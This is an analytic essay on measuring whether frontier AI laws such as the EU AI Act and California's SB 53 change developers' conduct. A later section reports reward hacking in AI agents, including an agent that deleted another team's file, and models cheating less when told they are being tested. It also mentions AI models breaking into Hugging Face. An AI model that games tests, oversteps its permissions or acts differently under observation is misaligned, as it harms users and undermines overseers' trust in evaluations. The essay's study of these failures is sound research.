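A few years without a catastrophe provide little evidence that a rule works. Suppose the risk is 1 percent per firm-year without the rule and half that with it. The chance that eight firms go three years without a catastrophe is then 79 percent without the rule and 89 percent with it. One catastrophe would not prove that the rule had failed either, since the chance of at least one is 11 percent even with the risk halved. These figures assume that the firms' risks are independent and constant. Neither assumption is likely to hold, because developers use similar methods and a quiet year with one generation of models is weak evidence about the next.

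Lesser incidents are common enough to count, but detecting a change in their rate is slow. In the earlier example, a rule cut serious incidents from ten a year to seven. Even an evaluator who knew the old average exactly would need about six years of counts to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting that cut.

### One safety policy for the whole world

The European securities directives were informative because countries adopted them at different times. Frontier AI laws also take effect at different times in different places, but a developer usually has one safety framework and sells the same models everywhere.

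Suppose an EU rule leads a developer to raise the share of its models that outsiders test before release from 40 to 80 percent. The developer makes this change everywhere, so American users benefit as much as European ones. Because of this spillover, a difference-in-differences comparison of the EU and the US gives (80 − 40) − (80 − 40) = 0, although the rule raised testing by 40 percentage points.

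The United States isn't an unregulated comparison group. California, New York and Illinois now have similar frontier AI laws, according to AEI. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from an American advocacy group, says the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria.

Release dates are one kind of company conduct that does differ by place. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 GovAI report by Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, starts from the fact that companies have sometimes released models late in both places, or not at all. The UK has no general AI statute, so the AI Act alone is unlikely to explain a delay that affects both. A delay in the EU only would be better evidence of the Act's effect, but only on availability, because a company could have spent the extra weeks on safety tests or on legal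 advice.

### The year between Europe's duties and its powers

Timing within Europe is more promising. The duties on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to exactly a year later. During that year, companies were legally bound by the duties but faced no prospect of an EU fine for breaking them. Insider-trading laws seemed to do little until they were enforced, and this gap allows a similar test. Conduct should change around August 2025 if a legal duty is enough, and change further around August 2026 if enforcement matters.

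*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the office could deal informally with developers during the first year and could compel them afterwards, so the contrast between the two periods is weaker than one between no enforcement and enforcement. Refusing an information request can now cost a company up to 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million. Companies had known since 2024 when enforcement would start, so some of their response probably came early. An evaluator should plot conduct month by month and look for improvement as the date approached.

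| Conduct to track | Where the record is | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a summary of training data | Developers' websites | Companies may have prepared early |
| Explaining changes to a safety framework | Public versions, and copies sent to the AI Office | Developers choose when to revise |
| Reporting serious incidents | AI Office files | The 2026 break-ins made everyone look harder |
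| Releasing models in Europe later than in America | Release announcements | Washington was holding back releases too |
| Running models in sealed test environments | Companies' answers to the AI Office | OpenAI had its own reasons to tighten security |

The events of 2026 confound most of these measurements. SB 53 took effect in January. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in 17 days before the Commission's powers began. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August members of Congress demanded urgent action and the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but is not making the framework public. Other parts of the AI Act also took effect on August 2. According to 高, these include duties to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to mark AI-generated content, though systems already on sale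 have until December 2 to start marking. The new complaint channels also made the Commission more likely to hear of violations just as it gained the power to punish them.

Training-data summaries are the best outcome to study, because a hacking scandal gives a developer no obvious reason to publish one. Older models, which are exempt until August 2027, can also serve as a comparison group. Suppose that 40 percent of the models that need a summary have one in July 2026 and 80 percent do by the following February, while the share among exempt models rises from 10 to 20 percent. The estimated effect of enforcement is the 40-point rise minus the 10-point rise, or 30 percentage points. This would be an underestimate if enforcement also led companies to publish summaries for their older models.

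The Commission could do better by using a lottery for its copyright questions, which went to far more companies than just the frontier developers. In a later round, it could draw 15 of 30 companies to receive questions first and send them to the rest three months later. There are about 155 million ways to make that draw, so the number of possible assignments would no longer limit how small the p-value could be. If 10 of the first 15 companies published a summary in those three months and only 4 of the others did, the one-sided p-value would be about 3 percent.

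Comparing companies that signed the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice with those that did not would be weak evidence of whether the rules work. The Commission says that signatories can expect more trust and other companies more information requests. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and calls Meta the most prominent holdout. Comparing Meta with those five allows only six possible assignments, so a permutation test could not produce a p-value below about 17 percent. Meta also chose not to sign, so the Code might not be the cause of any difference.

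Christoph also points to the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened its first case within months of the duties taking effect and fined nobody in the first year, but Christoph says platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission act. He offers no comparison to support this, though it fits with European share markets improving before regulators had brought any cases. If he is right, an evaluator who waits for the first AI fine before looking for an effect will miss its start.

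### Developers close to the legal threshold

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 training calculations, and California's threshold is 10^26. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* notes that South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also uses 10^26. An evaluator could compare safety testing of models just above a threshold with testing of models just below it.

There may be only a few models near the threshold, and some of their developers will have known about it in advance. A company can stop training at 9 × 10^24 calculations to stay below it, much as an employer can stop hiring at 49 people. A company with models on both sides may also run the same tests on both, which would hide the rule's effect. The result would apply to the smallest regulated models, while the concern is mostly about the largest.

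Tracking developers as they grow is probably more useful. Companies cross a threshold at different times, so an evaluator can compare how each one's behavior changed between the year before and the year after with how similar companies still below the threshold changed over the same period. This requires a list of developers on both sides of the threshold. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that SB 53 has no registration requirement and relies on regulators to identify the developers it covers. Even a confidential register of each developer's revenue and largest training run would let the state see which developers were approaching the threshold and which had stopped just short of it.

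### Drawing checks by lot

If an agency randomly picks four of eight firms to inspect, there are only 70 possible assignments, but repeating the draw the next quarter raises the number to 4,900. However, a firm inspected in spring may still be careful in summer, when it is in the comparison group, which would make inspections look less effective than they are.

The agency can also check a random sample of each firm's claims. Suppose a developer's published documents contain 200 checkable claims, such as "we tested this model for help with cyberattacks before release." Inspectors check 30 at random and find 3 false. The estimated share of false claims is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 27 percent. If they find none, the upper bound is about 10 percent by the rule of three.

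Checking a firm's claims shows how accurate they are, but not whether the prospect of inspection made them more accurate. To measure that effect, an agency could divide the claims by topic, choose half of the topics at random, and announce in advance that it will check those closely this year. Afterwards it would check all the topics. If claims on the announced topics were more accurate, the prospect of inspection probably made the difference. The firm might move staff off the other topics to prepare, a form of displacement within the company that would exaggerate the effect. The agency also can't honestly repeat the experiment, because firms will learn that it checks every topic in the end.

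Someone with access has to do the checking. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that outsiders without access to a developer's internal models and systems can confirm little beyond what the developer chooses to tell them. *Position* (2026), which criticizes relying on tests of models' behavior, similarly concludes that a developer can obey SB 53 while its safety claims remain unverifiable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that, as in other industries, independent auditors examine confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

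Who pays the auditors matters as much as what they can see. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in ran on credits that OpenAI paid for, and that one such investigation cost $400,000 in tokens, the units in which companies bill for AI use. It also reports that California passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Many other governments want mandatory audits too, and lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). Auditors of plants in Gujarat became more honest when a central fund paid them and somebody else repeated a sample of their readings. Certifying auditors would not by itself change who pays them or ensure that anyone rechecks their work.

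### Recording the baseline in time

There are no figures from before New York City's hiring law took effect, and they can no longer be collected. Frontier developers' documents also disappear. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text under the same label or web address, and three earlier versions of an Anthropic compliance document that the company had removed from its website.

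Zhu has preserved much of the surviving record in a public collection of 43 framework versions, each with a digital fingerprint that makes later changes detectable. A regulator could preserve evidence that only it can demand in the same way, such as incident logs, safety team staffing and the time spent testing each model.

Evaluators can still collect some baselines. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to 高. Those rules cover far more firms than the frontier rules do, and evaluators have at least a year to record what the firms do now. The firms already know the rules are coming, so this baseline may include some early compliance.

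### Time from incident to report

Catastrophes are too rare to count, so evaluators have to rely on intermediate outcomes, which change sooner and more often and should be connected to harm. One is how long a developer takes to report an incident. New York usually allows 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

The share of all incidents reported to the state on time is a better measure of a reporting rule than the average reporting delay. Any incident that surfaces some other way counts as late. Suppose a developer has ten serious incidents a year. Before the rule, it reports about eight of them to the state, after 20 days on average. Under the rule, it reports only the four simplest, after 5 days. The average delay falls by three-quarters, but the developer reports half as many incidents.

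A developer can also delay the start of timing by taking longer to decide that something was an incident. OpenAI, for example, had noticed irregular activity two months before the Hugging Face break-in became public. Evaluators should therefore measure from the first alert in the logs, which would require someone outside the company to see those logs.

The dates of reports may show whether a deadline has any effect. If reports cluster on days 13 to 15, California's deadline is probably prompting them. If they all arrive on day 2, New York's deadline may be the reason, or the company may have reported promptly without any deadline.

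Faster reports prevent harm only if somebody acts on them. Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that one developer's report can prompt another to run its own checks. To establish whether faster reports prevent harm, an evaluator would record how quickly other developers fixed the same weakness after each report and how often the same kind of incident recurred.

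### Promises kept

If compliance with SB 53 is measured as the share of promises in a developer's framework that it keeps, the developer can raise its score by deleting promises it breaks. A developer that keeps 30 of 40 promises scores 75 percent. If it deletes the 10 it was breaking, its score rises to 100 percent without any change in its conduct.

Zhu followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Of the substantive changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers explained eight of the revisions, but readers couldn't have identified 64 percent of the substantive changes, counting new commitments, from those explanations. For 30 percent, the explanation didn't mention even the general type of commitment. Developers were more open about strengthening commitments than weakening them. Readers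 couldn't have identified 52 percent of the strengthened commitments, compared with 70 percent of the weakened ones. Google DeepMind, for instance, replaced a threshold that gave doubling as an example of faster AI research with one that gave no number, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Explanations were no more complete after SB 53 began requiring developers to give reasons for changes. Developers left 60 percent of changes unidentified in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five after it. Zhu draws no causal conclusion, and eight revisions are too few to support one.

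The exact figures call for some caution. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, Zhu settled the disagreements, and no other person coded the documents independently. Some of the documents belong to Anthropic, which makes Claude. When Zhu gave a sample to two other Claude models, the main rates moved by a few points, and weakenings were still the majority.

To stop developers from improving their scores by deleting promises, an evaluator would score each developer against the promises in force on a fixed date and report later additions separately. The developer above would then stay at 75 percent. Some deletions will be sensible, because a test can become obsolete, but the developer would have to justify each one. Zhu suggests requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. The EU's AI Office could calculate Zhu's measure itself, since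 signatories to the Code must send the office each new version within five business days.

Promises also differ in how much they matter, but a simple count gives publishing a report on time the same weight as keeping a dangerous model in a sealed environment. After every serious incident, an investigator could record which promise, if kept, would have prevented it. Over several years, these records would show which promises deserve the most weight, though only for the kinds of harm that have already occurred.

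### Cheating in independent tests

Misconduct by the models is the easiest of these outcomes to measure often. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to appear successful without properly doing the task. The tracker runs 20 models through 25 ordinary scenarios and averages the share of runs in which each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared storage area and deleted a large file another team was still using.

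The rates run from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low rate alone is weak evidence that the law worked, because rates vary widely even among models made by one company under one set of laws. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6 percent, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. An evaluator would have to compare successive versions of the same product line, and even then commercial pressure could explain the improvement, since customers don't want agents that delete their files.

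An average can also hide how a model's cheating is spread across scenarios. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A model would score 4 percent if it cheated every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated 4 percent of the time in all of them.

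A cruder measure is whether a model ever cheats. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). This measure treats a model that cheats once in a thousand runs the same as one that cheats every time, so it would miss almost any improvement a rule could bring.

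Developers could game the score by training on similar tasks, so Gray Swan keeps its test items private. A model that can tell it is being tested is a harder problem. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice added one line to a test, telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment used one test environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. On peralice's broader benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, yet Gray Swan gives the two the same score, so at least one of these tests is a poor guide to how the models behave in ordinary use.

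Running each test with and without such a line and publishing both rates would partly solve this. It would be better to compare test scores with how much cheating reviewers find in a random sample of real work, but only the developer and its customers have access to that work. Another limitation is that the tracker covers only released models, while one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

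The link to harm rests on the idea that small-scale cheating predicts worse conduct when more is at stake, as Cawley (2026) claims in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. The study supports the idea for models within one company's experiments. An evaluator could test whether public scores predict real accidents by ranking the 20 models by cheating rate and later checking which had the most incidents per million hours of use.

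### What the proposals now on offer would measure

The most detailed plan for putting SB 53 into practice is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. It takes its title and approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Under this approach, the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* describes the law mainly as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. It calls for California to get enough information about serious incidents and build up its capacity for evaluation, and it discusses which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

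Success on those terms would be valuable, but it would not show that SB 53 had changed developers' conduct. California could learn a great deal about AI risks even if the law had changed nothing about how developers behave. The choices the report discusses would still determine whether anyone can estimate the law's effect later. A detailed framework contains more promises that an inspector can check, and sorting incidents consistently makes one year's count comparable with the next. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, now works at the state office that receives the incident reports.

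*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, from August 2026, scores a country's AI laws, strategies and official guidance on 25 criteria, from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified), and requires a citation to the provision supporting each score. The measurability criterion covers whether a policy states its objective, a baseline, an indicator, a reporting period and who will collect the results, which is nearly everything an evaluator would want a legislature to settle in advance.

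But the criterion accounts for only about 3.3 percent of the total, because it is one of six in a category worth 20 percent. A country that went from no provision for measurement to a complete one would gain about 0.13 points on the five-point scale. On legal force, the EU's AI Act would get a 5 and Singapore's voluntary guidance a 2, whatever companies in either place do.

Its creators say that a score is not evidence of enforcement or results, and they leave later studies to compare scores with incident data and compliance records. That comparison would be worth making, but it would have the limits described at the start of this section. The framework covers eight jurisdictions, so if four had strong laws and four had weak ones, there would again be 70 possible ways to assign the laws. Many developers also sell their models in most of the eight under the same safety policies.
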